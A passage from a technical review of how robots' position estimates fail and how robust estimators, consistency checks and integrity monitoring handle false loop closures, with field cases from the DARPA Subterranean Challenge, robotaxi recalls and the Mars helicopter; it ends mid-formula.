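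An attack can be weaker when carried out physically, as when the lidar spoofer reached only a third of the sensor's layers. A printed pattern would have to work despite glare, motion blur and changing distance, which the inserted patterns of Nemcovsky and colleagues reproduce only in part. Physical tests can also show that researchers have ranked the threats wrongly, as the lidar trial did. Defences need physical tests too, and the inertial check has so far been tested only against simulated attacks.

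Both lidar studies attacked a real sensor from outside and measured the error in the estimated path, but the scan matching they disrupted is not learned. The most realistic tests of learned odometry and place recognition used real robots or real video, with the perturbation added in software. Nemcovsky and colleagues had a drone, a screen and a motion-capture system in one room, so a natural next experiment would be to display the pattern on the screen.

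## What robots in the field have shown

In the best-documented field failures, pose errors came from impacts, poor sensor data, outdated maps or places that look alike, and no investigation has so far traced one to a mistake by a learned component. Where a robot did misrecognise something, the mistake seems to have affected its driving decisions directly, without moving its position estimate. These cases are limited evidence that recognition mistakes rarely move a robot's position estimate, because the robots with the most open records barely used learned components to find their position.

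### Tunnels that look alike

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a three-year robotics competition run by a US defence research agency, ended in 2021. Teams of robots had under an hour to explore an unknown underground network and report the positions of objects such as mobile phones and fire extinguishers to within 5 m. *Present and Future of SLAM in Extreme Underground Environments* (Ebadi, Bernreiter and colleagues, 2022) compares the systems of six teams and includes "dirty details" that technical papers often omit.

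The teams relied mainly on lidar, and their odometry drifted by only 0.1 to 0.5% of the distance travelled. Over 1 km, even that drift can reach the scoring tolerance, so long runs needed loop closures. But tunnels and mines are repetitive, and *LAMP* (2020), which describes team CoSTAR's system, warns that false loop closures are frequent in such places. The teams handled this risk differently.

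| Team | How it closed loops |
|---|---|
| CERBERUS | Only at the base station, where an operator could remove a robot's map |
| CoSTAR | At the base station, mostly between nearby poses, with two ways to reject outliers |
| CSIRO | On every robot, between poses that were close given their uncertainty, with a cost that limits the pull of outliers |
| CTU-CRAS-Norlab | Not at all |
| Explorer | Between nearby poses, or by matching sensor data to a database of earlier places |
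| MARBLE | On every robot, between poses at most 2 m apart |

Searching for loop closures only near the current position estimate rules out distant look-alikes, such as a similar tunnel 300 m away. Like DROID-SLAM's search, it can miss true loops once drift grows. With 0.5% drift, that could happen to MARBLE's robot after 400 m, but MARBLE judged its odometry good enough to accept this risk. The short search radius also saved computing time and helped to avoid false links between different floors.

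CoSTAR processed data from a four-robot run in the final event twice, once with outlier rejection and once without. Without it, false loop closures badly distorted the shared map. Ebadi and colleagues report that the method rejected "up to 90% outlier loop closures" in the final. CERBERUS, which won that event, found that one robot's bad map could "break" the whole team's map, but merging maps usually helped. It reduced the mean position errors of CERBERUS's four robots from 0.23–1.29 m to 0.20–0.36 m, although one robot's mean rotation error rose from 0.9° to 2.3°.

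Learned components had few ways to cause these errors. CoSTAR used a graph neural network to predict which candidate closures would improve the map most, and checked those first. A separate geometric alignment of the two scans then produced the measurement. A bad prediction could therefore waste time or leave drift uncorrected, but it could not create a false closure unless the alignment failed too. CSIRO's team used the four cameras on each ground robot to find objects, but not for SLAM. If the detector mistook a pipe for a fire extinguisher, the team might lose points, but the robot's estimated path would not change.

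Object detection indirectly disturbed localisation on CTU-CRAS-Norlab's drones. The detectors competed with SLAM and flight control for processor time, and the resulting delays could trigger emergency behaviour. The team solved this by giving the critical programs priority.

Physical shocks were a more common problem. Ebadi and colleagues list falls, drops and collisions among the common causes of localisation failure across most of the systems. CSIRO's estimator rarely diverged in testing, and almost every time it did, a hard impact had interrupted the sensors or hardware was failing. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) similarly reports that, on rough, sandy ground, two tracked robots vibrated more than a wheeled one and had much larger position errors, probably because the vibration degraded their lidar odometry.

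### Look-alike rooms, correctly recognised

Camera-based systems also produce many false closures in repetitive buildings. For *Resilient and Distributed Multi-Robot Visual SLAM*, Tian, Chang and colleagues (2023) drove eight rovers a combined 7.8 km through the buildings, grounds and tunnels of the MIT campus. Their system proposed matches by counting visual words, then checked them with hand-designed ORB features. Only about a quarter of the roughly 1,300 loop closures it accepted were within 10 cm and 10° of the truth. Some of the others may still have joined the right places, since a match to the right doorway that is 15 cm off also fails this test.

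*Hydra-Multi* (2023) describes a system that builds maps of labelled objects and rooms. On a dataset with many student rooms, up to 80–90% of the loop closures its front end detected were outliers. The researchers attribute this to rooms with similar layouts and identical furniture. Desk, bed and chair are correct labels in every room, so a better object classifier would not remove the ambiguity. Telling the rooms apart requires something that differs between them, such as a door number.

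### Robotaxis with a wrong map and a plausible position

Robotaxi failures leave a different kind of record, because US manufacturers must file a report when they recall vehicles for a safety defect. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

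- The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car steer away.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman suspects in *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the map made the pole's location look like a safe place to pull over. On this account, perception and the map affected the driving decision directly. Nothing in Waymo's report suggests that the car's position estimate was wrong.

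Waymo corrected both the software and the map, and told The Robot Report that this was "a mapping and software issue". But its recall report lists the cause as "not reported", so it is unclear whether a neural network produced the damage score, or whether a person or a program left the road edge out of the map.

A more serious crash also involved a map error. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward and dragged her about 6 m. According to Cruise, the system had classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A "semantic mapping error", in which the system failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, also contributed.

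Carrier Management (2024), a trade news site, described this as "an error about where the car itself was", which sounds like a localisation fault. Cruise's wording suggests that the car's coordinates may instead have been correct while the map gave the wrong information about its lane. Cruise released the engineering analysis only in redacted form, and its summary does not explain how the mapping error arose. It is fairly clear how the map affected the car's actions, but there is no account of how perception affected the map.

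According to Koopman's (2024) reconstruction in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the car moved off about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, before a remote operator could assess the situation. A front wheel then spun at perhaps 32 km/h against the trapped pedestrian, while the car moved at no more than 12 km/h. The system never recognised that someone was underneath, but it detected the wheel slip and stopped the car. If it had not detected the slip, the car might have continued for up to 30 m. The car used machine learning to predict the pedestrian's movements before the crash, but Koopman does not connect that component with the mapping error.

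### Missed signs and a false alarm

The clearest recognition failures on the roads are more recent. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports seven more in the San Francisco area in May. According to the recall notice, the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

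A closed lane makes a stored map wrong, and recognising the sign or the cones is one way to correct it. A missed sign can therefore leave the map wrong without affecting the pose. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November and was still working on the remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

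The developer Pony.ai issued a recall over a faulty localisation check, although the car's position estimate was correct. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) describes a test drive in California during which an ordinary coding error caused the check to flag a harmless rounding error as a location mismatch. The check shut down the driving system, and less than two and a half seconds later the car hit a street sign.

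Other filings describe behaviour that could be caused by a position error, a wrong lane map or a bad plan. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) warns of "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Vehicle Safety Recalls' summary of a Zoox recall, *Ads software error may cause vehicle to cross center line* (2025), describes cars that could cross into oncoming traffic near intersections.

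### On Mars, in the air and in the laboratory

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity provides the most complete example of a perception failure affecting a robot's motion. Its navigation system used a downward-facing camera to track visual features on the ground, which its designers had expected to be flat and pebbly. On its last flight, in January 2024, it hovered 12 m above steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that about 20 seconds after take-off, the system could no longer find enough features to track. Of several scenarios, the investigators consider it most likely that navigation errors then led to a landing at high horizontal speed, and all four rotor blades snapped. In that scenario, the failure resulted from a lack of trackable features and required no map error or wrong label.

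In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut down their propellers 66 and 56 m above a test range in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that faulty lidar readings had made the software treat the drones as already landed, and that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. But Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the official final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the probable cause, which is an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. This position error immediately affected the drones' actions, but none of these accounts attributes it to a learned component.

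Maps can also be wrong because people entered incorrect information or because the world has changed since they were made. NTSB Reports (2026) describes a cargo drone that hit a tree during descent because the mission plan contained an inaccurate obstacle height. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), researchers mapped a room for a Spot robot and then moved tables into it. They think the outdated map made the robot's position estimate drift slightly, and that the drift added up to an error in the position of its hand. The robot's most frequent failure was dropping an object just outside its container, though the container may also have been out of place.

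*Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) reports the causes of failure for a robot that followed signs and asked people for directions. Incorrect detections made up 33% of the causes recorded in real-world failures, missed detections 27% and SLAM failures 7%. The robot often mistook posters for signs or room labels and wasted time reading them. The percentages correspond to five, four and one out of 15, so the SLAM figure may reflect a single event. Each failure could have up to three causes, and the tally does not show whether one cause led to another.

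### Why the record contains no failure rates

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of faults and a measure of exposure, such as hours or kilometres driven. Recall reports provide neither for localisation. They count the vehicles that ran the affected software, which can far exceed the number of reported events. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after 13 reported events, and 672 cars after one collision with a pole.

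Collisions are also a poor guide to how often localisation fails, because other sensors and checks can stop a fault from causing one. Suppose one fleet has 1,000 localisation faults a year and catches 99% of them, while another has 100 and catches 90%. Each has ten uncaught faults. If one in ten of those causes a collision, both fleets report one collision a year, although the first has ten times as many faults.

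Warehouse infrastructure can hide SLAM errors. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) notes that SLAM remains difficult in highly dynamic surroundings and that structured indoor sites often have dedicated localisation infrastructure. If a robot corrects its position from fixed markers every few metres, a false match may never change its route noticeably.

Faults without consequences seldom become public. Pony.ai fixed its faulty check within a day, but filed its report four months later, after the regulator asked for it. If the car had stopped without hitting the sign, the public might never have learned of the fault.

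Outsiders can use research recordings such as 4Seasons to compare an estimated path with a reference, but companies seldom publish the logs needed to do this for a commercial fleet. An operator could still report, without releasing raw data, how often per 1,000 km its position sources disagreed by more than half a metre and which source was wrong. If it listed learned components separately, readers could see how often recognition errors reach the pose estimate in normal use.

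## Estimators built to tolerate false measurements

Some false matches will get past any front end, and in a plain sum of squares the worst-fitting measurement has the most influence on the estimate. Many back ends therefore no longer minimise a plain sum of squares. Some change the objective so that a very bad fit has little effect on the estimate, while others look for a set of measurements that agree with one another and drop the rest. Both approaches work well when the false matches are scattered, but can fail when they share an error, as repeated recognition mistakes often do.

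### Limiting the pull of one measurement

Let $e$ be the residual of a match in standard deviations. In a sum of squares it adds $e^2$. A *truncated cost* stops growing at a threshold $\bar c$:

$$\rho(e) = \min(e^2, \bar c^2) = \min_{\omega \in \{0,1\}} \; \omega\, e^2 + (1-\omega)\, \bar c^2 .$$

The threshold is the largest error that the designer expects from a correct measurement. The penalty is constant for errors above the threshold, so those measurements don't influence the estimate. The second form uses a yes-or-no variable $\omega$ to decide whether to keep the measurement, which adds a penalty of $e^2$, or reject it, which adds $\bar c^2$.

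Suppose the corridor robot, whose odometry has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, gets a false match that implies a position 100 m away. A sum of squares moves its estimate by 96 m, and a truncated cost leaves it in place. The Huber cost, a popular compromise that grows linearly beyond the threshold, moves it by 6.4 m if $\bar c^2 = 6.63$. Ten such matches that agree with each other would move it by 64 m. The Huber cost is easier to minimise than the truncated cost because it is convex and so adds no local minima, but Lajoie and colleagues warn that a single bad outlier can still spoil the result.

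Like the null hypothesis in a max-mixture, a truncated cost does little against a nearby false match. Keeping the match that resulted from mistaking the door for the window adds 3.85 to the cost, while rejecting it adds 6.63, so the solver keeps it and the estimate still moves to 10.96 m. For a single match, this is the same decision that the 99% gate made earlier, but unlike the gate, the solver can reverse it when more measurements arrive. One match can now move the estimate by at most 1.26 m, because the solver rejects any match with a gap above 1.31 m.

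If the robot's position estimate has drifted several metres, even a correct loop closure starts out beyond the threshold, on the flat part of the cost. It has no influence on the estimate there, so a solver that only takes steps that lower the cost may never use it.

### Switchable constraints

Sünderhauf and Protzel's *switchable constraints* replace the yes-or-no decision with a dial. As *AEROS* (2021) explains, their method gives each loop closure $j$ a switch variable $s_j$ and estimates it together with the poses. With the simplest weighting, the cost is

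$$\sum_i \lVert e_i^{\text{odometry}} \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert s_j\, e_j \rVert^2 + \sum_j \Phi\,(1 - s_j)^2 , \qquad 0 \le s_j \le 1 .$$

All switches start at 1, so the solver first treats every loop closure as correct. Lowering a switch weakens its loop closure, and the last term penalizes this. Without that penalty, the solver would minimize the total error by switching off every loop closure.

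For a fixed residual, the switch value that minimizes the cost is $s_j = \Phi/(\Phi + e_j^2)$. Substituting it into the cost gives $\Phi e_j^2/(\Phi + e_j^2)$, which grows quadratically for small residuals and levels off at $\Phi$ for large ones. This is the Geman-McClure cost, which statisticians had used long before. Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019) point out in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* that SLAM researchers often used such switches without noticing that they were equivalent to robust costs.

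The estimate depends heavily on $\Phi$. In the corridor, a solver that starts at 10 m with $\Phi = 1$ sets the switch for the window to about 0.01, and the estimate moves by a few millimetres. With $\Phi = 10$, the estimate moves to 10.96 m. The lower value works better here only because the match is false. If the robot had drifted by 1 m and the match were correct, every number in the calculation would be the same, and $\Phi = 1$ would switch off the measurement that could have corrected the drift.

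*AEROS* lists two drawbacks of switch variables. Each loop closure adds one to the optimisation, and when there are many, some false loop closures may keep enough weight to distort the whole map. Dynamic covariance scaling (DCS) avoids the extra variables by computing each weight directly from the residual, but it also has a parameter $\Phi$ to tune.

### Graduated non-convexity, step by step

Yang and colleagues' method, *graduated non-convexity*, addresses the dependence on a starting guess. It begins with a smoothed cost that has no flat part within the range of the data, then gradually changes it into the truncated cost. The cost is convex when the parameter $\mu$ is near zero and approaches the truncated cost as $\mu$ grows. Here $r_i$ is the residual of measurement $i$, in the same units as $\bar c$.

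1. Give every measurement a weight of 1 and solve the ordinary least-squares problem.
2. Take the largest residual $r_{\max}$ and set $\mu = \bar c^2/(2 r_{\max}^2 - \bar c^2)$.
3. Compute new weights from the current residuals:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & r_i^2 \le \frac{\mu}{\mu+1}\,\bar c^2 \\[2pt] \frac{\bar c}{r_i}\sqrt{\mu(\mu+1)} - \mu & \text{in between} \\[2pt] 0 & r_i^2 \ge \frac{\mu+1}{\mu}\,\bar c^2 \end{cases}$$

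4. Solve the least-squares problem again with these weights, multiply $\mu$ by 1.4 and return to step 3. Stop when the weighted sum of squared residuals settles.

Suppose four measurements put the robot at 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 m, and $\bar c$ is 0.3 m. The plain average is 11.0 m. The first weights are about 0.016 for each correct measurement and 0.002 for the false one, which brings the estimate to 10.17 m. The false measurement is then 3.83 m off and the cut-off has fallen to 3.59 m, so the second round gives it zero weight and the estimate ends at 10.0 m.

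In a real map, rotations make step 4 hard to solve. Yang and colleagues use a solver called SE-Sync, which needs no starting guess. That makes each round reliable, but the whole sequence is not guaranteed to end at the lowest point of the truncated cost.

They tested the method on INTEL and CSAIL, two standard mapping datasets. They left the odometry unchanged and added false loop closures between random pairs of poses. On INTEL, errors stayed acceptable until 70 to 80% of the loop closures were false, and on CSAIL the truncated version tolerated 90%. DCS's errors grew steadily with the share of false closures, even though the researchers had picked the best of three settings for it. A separate test in *Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022) found that the truncated version tolerated 90% on both datasets, while a version with the Geman-McClure cost failed at around 60 to 70%. The method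 proposed in that paper matched the truncated version on CSAIL and ran 14 to 39 times faster.

Random false loop closures are easy to handle because they contradict one another, so the correct closures form the largest group that agrees, even though they are only a tenth of the total. With perceptual aliasing, where different places look alike, false closures can also agree with one another, and the correct ones may no longer be the largest group.

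### When the false measurements agree

Pairwise consistency checking uses agreement directly. If a robot follows a loop closure from one pose to another and returns along the odometry, it should end where it began. *DARE-SLAM* (2021) describes a back end that rejects loop closures for which this round trip leaves a large error. It also compares loop closures with each other. For one closure $z_{ik}$ between poses $i$ and $k$ and another $z_{jl}$ between $j$ and $l$, the test is

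$$\big\lVert \log\big( z_{ik}^{-1}\; \hat x_{ij}\; z_{jl}\; \hat x_{lk} \big) \big\rVert_{\Sigma} \le \gamma ,$$

where $\hat x_{ij}$ and $\hat x_{lk}$ are the odometry between the poses and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The product describes a closed tour through both loop closures, so it should be close to the identity. The method then draws a graph with a node for each loop closure and an edge between every two that agree, and keeps the largest set in which every pair has an edge. Finding that set exactly can take too long, so practical versions use approximations.

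Suppose the robot stands at 10 m in a corridor with identical doors 3 m apart. Five matches give its position as 10.0, 10.1, 12.9, 13.0 and 13.1 m. The last three come from frames in which the front end confused a door with its neighbour. With a tolerance of 0.3 m, the two correct measurements agree with each other, but the three false ones also agree and form the largest consistent set. The robot's estimate becomes 13.0 m with a reported standard deviation of 6 cm, so the 3 m error is about 50 times the reported standard deviation.

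The other methods do no better here. In units of the measurement noise, the truncated cost is lower at 13.0 m (20) than at 10.05 m (27.5). Graduated non-convexity starts from the average, 11.82 m, and moves to 12.39 m. It drops both correct measurements in the second round of weights, just as it dropped the false one in the earlier case. Each method treats the three false measurements as independent evidence, though they all come from a single confusion.

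As before, only the odometry can rule out the shift. If it reads 10 m, it rules out the shift for about the first 120 m of driving, until its standard deviation reaches 1.1 m.

### Deciding while the robot drives

Most of these methods are better suited to processing a finished recording than to running on a moving robot. *TACO* (Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer, 2026) checks loop closures in two steps. When a new closure arrives, a quick test checks whether it is consistent with those already accepted, using only the part of the graph that it affects. After a set number of acceptances, a second step reviews the recent ones using switchable constraints and removes any that no longer fit. Without that review, an accepted false closure would distort the estimate used to judge the next one, which is how the corridor robot came to reject a correctly labelled door.

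With up to 50% false loop closures, the method succeeded in more than 90% of two-dimensional trials and 83% of three-dimensional ones. It took about 45 ms on average in two dimensions and 100 ms in three, fast enough to use while the robot is moving. But it failed in up to one in six three-dimensional trials, which is a high rate for an unsupervised robot.

Olivastri and colleagues state two assumptions that most of this literature leaves implicit. One is that most loop closures are correct. This does not always hold in field data, as the *Hydra-Multi* recordings of near-identical student rooms showed.

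The other assumption is that odometry contains noise but no outliers. This is reasonable for wheels on a dry floor, but less so for a network that estimates motion from images. Suppose such a network overestimates distance by 5%, so that after 40 m the estimate is 2 m off, while the reported standard deviation is 0.2 m. A correct match to a mapped door, precise to 0.1 m, then has a normalized squared residual of 80, and a truncated cost with a threshold of 6.63 rejects it. A robust back end of this kind protects the odometry from bad loop closures, but when the odometry itself is wrong, it rejects the correct matches that would fix the error.

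### Treating related loop closures as a group

Because false loop closures tend to come in runs, Lajoie and colleagues add terms to the cost that link related ones. Each loop closure gets a label $\theta$, which is $+1$ if the solver accepts it and $-1$ if it doesn't. The loop closures then contribute

$$\sum_{j} \Big[ \tfrac{1+\theta_j}{2}\, e_j^2 + \tfrac{1-\theta_j}{2}\, \bar c^2 \Big] \; - \sum_{(j,k)\,\text{related}} c_{jk}\, \theta_j \theta_k .$$

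The first sum is the truncated cost again. The second rewards related loop closures for having the same label. The model is called discrete-continuous because it combines yes-or-no labels with continuous poses.

The reward shifts the threshold for accepting a loop closure. For a loop closure with $\bar c^2 = 9$ and two related neighbours, each with $c_{jk} = 1$, the threshold rises to 13 if the solver accepts both neighbours and falls to 5 if it rejects both. When the solver rejects the neighbours, it can therefore also reject a false loop closure that happens to fit well enough to pass alone.

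However, grouping does not solve the problem of the five measurements. The three false ones receive the same reward whether the solver accepts or rejects them all, so the comparison between 10 and 13 m is unchanged. To solve it, the model would have to count them as one measurement instead of three, and it has no term for that.

Lajoie and colleagues minimise the cost without a starting guess by solving a *convex relaxation*, an easier problem that allows more solutions than the original but has no local minima. If the relaxation's solution satisfies the conditions that were dropped, it solves the original problem exactly. Otherwise, they round the labels to yes or no, remove the rejected loop closures and optimise again.

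A simulated robot drove over a 20-by-10 grid of positions, and the researchers added groups of loop closures that were either all correct or all false. Even when 50% were false, the grouped model rejected every false loop closure and no correct ones. A version without the grouping terms accepted a few false ones. An older method called RRR, which clusters loop closures by time and checks the clusters for consistency, was slightly more accurate on this grid but much worse in a simulated city of straight streets. Separate false groups may be inconsistent with each other, so even the 50% case is easier than one in which most loop closures are false and consistent with each other.

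With the error threshold doubled, the model began to fail at 40% false loop closures, and the version with grouping failed earlier than the one without. Strong grouping terms also made the results worse when the researchers deliberately mixed correct and false loop closures in the same groups.

They then added 20 false loop closures, in random groups, to recordings from real robots. The table gives the average position error in centimetres for two of these recordings, measured against the path computed without the false closures.

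| Method | FR079 | CSAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Odometry alone | 28.4 | 144.8 |
| Switchable constraints | 27.5 | 146.3 |
| DCS, $\Phi = 1$ | 27.2 | 145.8 |
| DCS, $\Phi = 100$ | 12.5 | 5.2 |
| RRR, three settings | 5.2 to 5.5 | 5.0 to 6.1 |
| Grouped model | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The failures in the second and third rows have almost exactly the same error as odometry alone. This suggests that these methods kept out the false loop closures but also rejected most of the correct ones, as in the corridor with $\Phi = 1$. On a third recording, FRH, the odometry was accurate to 2 mm and every method did well.

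Twenty false loop closures are also far fewer than the simulations included. Judging by the numbers of poses and links in the recordings, they make up about 8% of the loop closures in FR079 and 14% in CSAIL. Lajoie and colleagues could use only small two-dimensional maps because their solver was slow.

### Certified as the best solution, and still wrong

A solver that uses a convex relaxation can sometimes prove that its solution is the best one, which an ordinary solver can't do. The relaxed problem allows more solutions, so its minimum is never higher than the true minimum, and no actual estimate has an objective value below the true minimum. An estimate whose objective value equals the relaxed minimum is therefore optimal. An algorithm that can provide this proof is called *certifiably optimal*.

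The certificate shows that the solver did not get stuck in a local minimum, but the best solution can still be false. With the five measurements, checking every subset by hand confirms that 13.0 m has the lowest truncated cost, so it is a certified optimum even though it is 3 m from the robot.

In *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, Carlone (2022) ran an experiment to find the rotation that aligns 50 pairs of directions, some of them false. The false pairs all followed one wrong rotation, so they agreed with each other perfectly. Minimising the truncated cost gave the correct rotation when less than half of the pairs were false, and the wrong one when more than half were. The certificate held in both cases, so it did not distinguish the correct rotation from the wrong one.

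A certified estimate can also be useless. When Lajoie and colleagues set the error threshold to a hundredth of the measurement noise, their method rejected every loop closure and returned the odometry path, yet the relaxation was exact. Carlone suggests that a robot could trust certified estimates and discard the others or treat them with more care. When false matches share a cause, this is safe only if something else keeps them in the minority.

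### Estimation contracts

Carlone calls such a condition an *estimation contract*. If the input measurements meet certain requirements, the estimate is provably close to the truth. The false measurements can take any values, including the worst an attacker could choose, whereas conformal bounds depend on a model's past errors.

Suppose that $\alpha n$ of $n$ measurements are correct, each with an error of at most $\bar c$, and that the estimator picks the position that fits the most measurements to within $\bar c$. The true position fits all the correct measurements, so the estimated position must fit at least $\alpha n$ measurements. The set of correct measurements and the set that fits the estimate therefore share at least $(2\alpha - 1)n$ members. If these shared measurements are enough to determine the position, the estimate is close to the true position.

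When the measurements are of a single number, one correct measurement that agrees with the estimate is enough to bound the error. If three of five measurements are correct, the truth and the estimate both lie within 0.3 m of the same correct measurement, so they are at most 0.6 m apart. If only two are correct, the estimate may agree with none of the correct measurements, so the contract does not bound the error.

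In general, if determining the unknown takes $\bar d$ measurements, the contract requires at least $(n + \bar d)/2$ of the $n$ measurements to be correct. The truncated cost needs a few more, depending on how noisy the correct measurements are.

The correct measurements must also be varied enough. Carlone illustrates this with 15 points, nine on the true plane and six on a false one. Three points determine a plane, so nine correct points meet the numerical requirement exactly. But four of the nine lie on the line where the two planes cross, so the false plane fits ten points and the estimator selects it. Similarly, in a long, smooth corridor, a few false lidar points can determine the estimated position along the corridor.

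These contracts apply to the best solution, so a robot can use them only when it has a certificate. Carlone also derives guarantees that hold without one. For correct measurements that cover all directions well enough, the error is at most

$$M\left(\frac{\alpha\eta}{2} + \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $M$ is the largest possible size of the unknown and $\eta$ is smaller the better the coverage. Two arbitrary answers can never be more than $2M$ apart, so the formula is informative only when the bracket is below 2.

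The theoretical guarantees are far more pessimistic than the experiments, partly because they cover the worst case and the experiments with random errors do not. In the rotation problem, the coverage condition held only for large $\eta$, for instance 3.75 with up to 10% false measurements, which gives 1.91 at 10%. The condition was easier to meet when each measurement fixed the whole rotation, and it then held with up to 50% false measurements. Another guarantee requires fewer than one false measurement in 200. The actual error stayed below 1° when false measurements were placed randomly.

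Carlone expects the results to extend to full SLAM, but for maps of realistic size the relaxations are too large for current solvers.

### Returning a list

When more than half of the measurements are false, no method that returns a single answer can guarantee that it is near the truth, because the false measurements may be consistent with a different answer. An algorithm can still return a short list with at least one entry guaranteed to be close to the truth. Statisticians call this *list-decodable* estimation.

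The version that Carlone adapts looks for sets of $\alpha n$ measurements that fit a common answer. It gives each measurement a weight $\omega_i$, requires the weights to add up to $\alpha n$, and minimises $\sum_i \omega_i^2$, which favours spreading the weight over every set that fits. In the five-measurement example, $\alpha n$ is 2. Putting all the weight on the correct pair gives a sum of squares of 2, while spreading it evenly, with 0.4 on each measurement, gives 0.8, so the relaxed solution covers both groups. The algorithm then extracts a candidate for each measurement, two at about 10 m and three at about 13 m.

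The theorem also bounds the length of the list, which has $N/\alpha$ entries for a number $N$ that the user chooses. If a fifth of the measurements are correct and $N = 10$, the list has 50 candidates, and at least one is close to the truth with a probability of at least 99.5%. This guarantee again depends on the coverage condition, which failed in Carlone's tests once more than half of the measurements were false.

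A simplified version worked much better than the theory can explain. When 80% of the directions followed one wrong rotation, the best candidate on its list was off by less than 4° on average. In an example with five rotations, each generating a fifth of the data, it recovered all five to within 2.6°. The relaxation usually produced no certificate in these tests, so an answer can be accurate without one. But processing 50 measurements took about three minutes, and Carlone judged the list by its most accurate entry, which a robot cannot identify from the list alone.

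The robot with the five measurements would have to choose between 10 and 13 m using evidence that does not depend on which door it saw, and one reading of a numbered wall tag would be enough.

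## Run-time checks and protection levels

In the corridor with identical doors, the robot's five measurements put it at 10.0, 10.1, 12.9, 13.0 and 13.1 m, and a robust back end estimates 13.0 m, which is 3 m from the true position. The robot has to detect that this estimate may be wrong before it can search for a numbered wall tag. Its reported uncertainty does not indicate a problem, because it is calculated without the residuals.

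In a *residual test*, the robot averages all five measurements, expresses each residual (the measurement's distance from the average) in standard deviations, then squares these values and adds them up. If all five measurements are correct and have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom (five measurements minus one unknown) and stays below 18.5 in 99.9% of cases. Here the sum is 1,047, so the robot raises an alarm.

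The alarm depends on the robot testing the measurements before it discards any. Suppose it instead drops the worst-fitting measurement, averages the rest, and repeats until the remaining measurements agree. It drops 10.0 and then 10.1. The remaining three give a sum of 2, below the threshold of 13.8, so the test passes even though the position is wrong.

Aviation has long used the residual test in *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), a check on satellite navigation. A GPS receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so with five or more satellites it can check whether the signals are consistent. RAIM also computes how large the position error could be when they are.

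### How much error can hide

In the earlier example of five equal measurements, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, an error of $b$ in one measurement moves the average by $b/5$. The faulty measurement is then $0.8b$ from the average and each of the others is $0.2b$ from it, so the squared distances add up to $0.8b^2$. Ignoring noise, the test passes as long as $0.8b^2/0.1^2$ is below 18.5, which allows a $b$ of up to 0.48 m. One fault can therefore cause a position error of about 0.10 m without failing the test.

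If two measurements are wrong by the same amount, the average moves by $0.4b$ and the squares add up to $1.2b^2$. Each can then be off by only 0.39 m, but together they hide an error of 0.16 m. For $k$ agreeing faults among $n$ measurements with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a threshold $T$, the hidden error is

$$E_k = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{k}{n\,(n-k)}}\;\sqrt{T}.$$

When $k = n$, the denominator is zero and the hidden error has no limit. A fault shared by all five measurements moves the average by the full $b$ and leaves every residual unchanged. This happens if all five refer to the same misidentified door, or if the whole map is offset.

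The *protection level* is the largest position error the test could miss, plus a margin for ordinary noise. The average of five measurements has a standard deviation of 4.5 cm, so a margin of three standard deviations adds 0.13 m.

| Agreeing faults | Hidden error | Protection level | Protection level if the test may miss 1 fault in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.23 m | 0.29 m |
| 2 | 0.16 m | 0.29 m | 0.39 m |
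| 3 | 0.24 m | 0.37 m | 0.52 m |
| 4 | 0.38 m | 0.52 m | 0.77 m |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

The last column is included because noise can also hide a fault from the check. The check misses a 0.48 m error in a single measurement more than a third of the time, and it misses larger errors less often. A designer who wants a stated probability of missing a fault has to allow for those larger errors too.

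A protection level can cover an error that the reported uncertainty does not. When the first corridor robot matched the door to the window, the squared residuals summed to 3.85, well below the 99.9% threshold of 10.8 for one redundant measurement. The actual error was 0.96 m, while three reported standard deviations came to 0.29 m and the simple protection level for a fault in the detector's measurement was 1.9 m.

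For a full pose, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write the linearised measurements, scaled to unit noise, as $z = Hx + v + f$, where $x$ is the pose, $v$ the noise and $f$ the fault. With $H^{\dagger}$ the matrix that gives the least-squares estimate, the ratio of hidden error to visible residual in direction $j$ is

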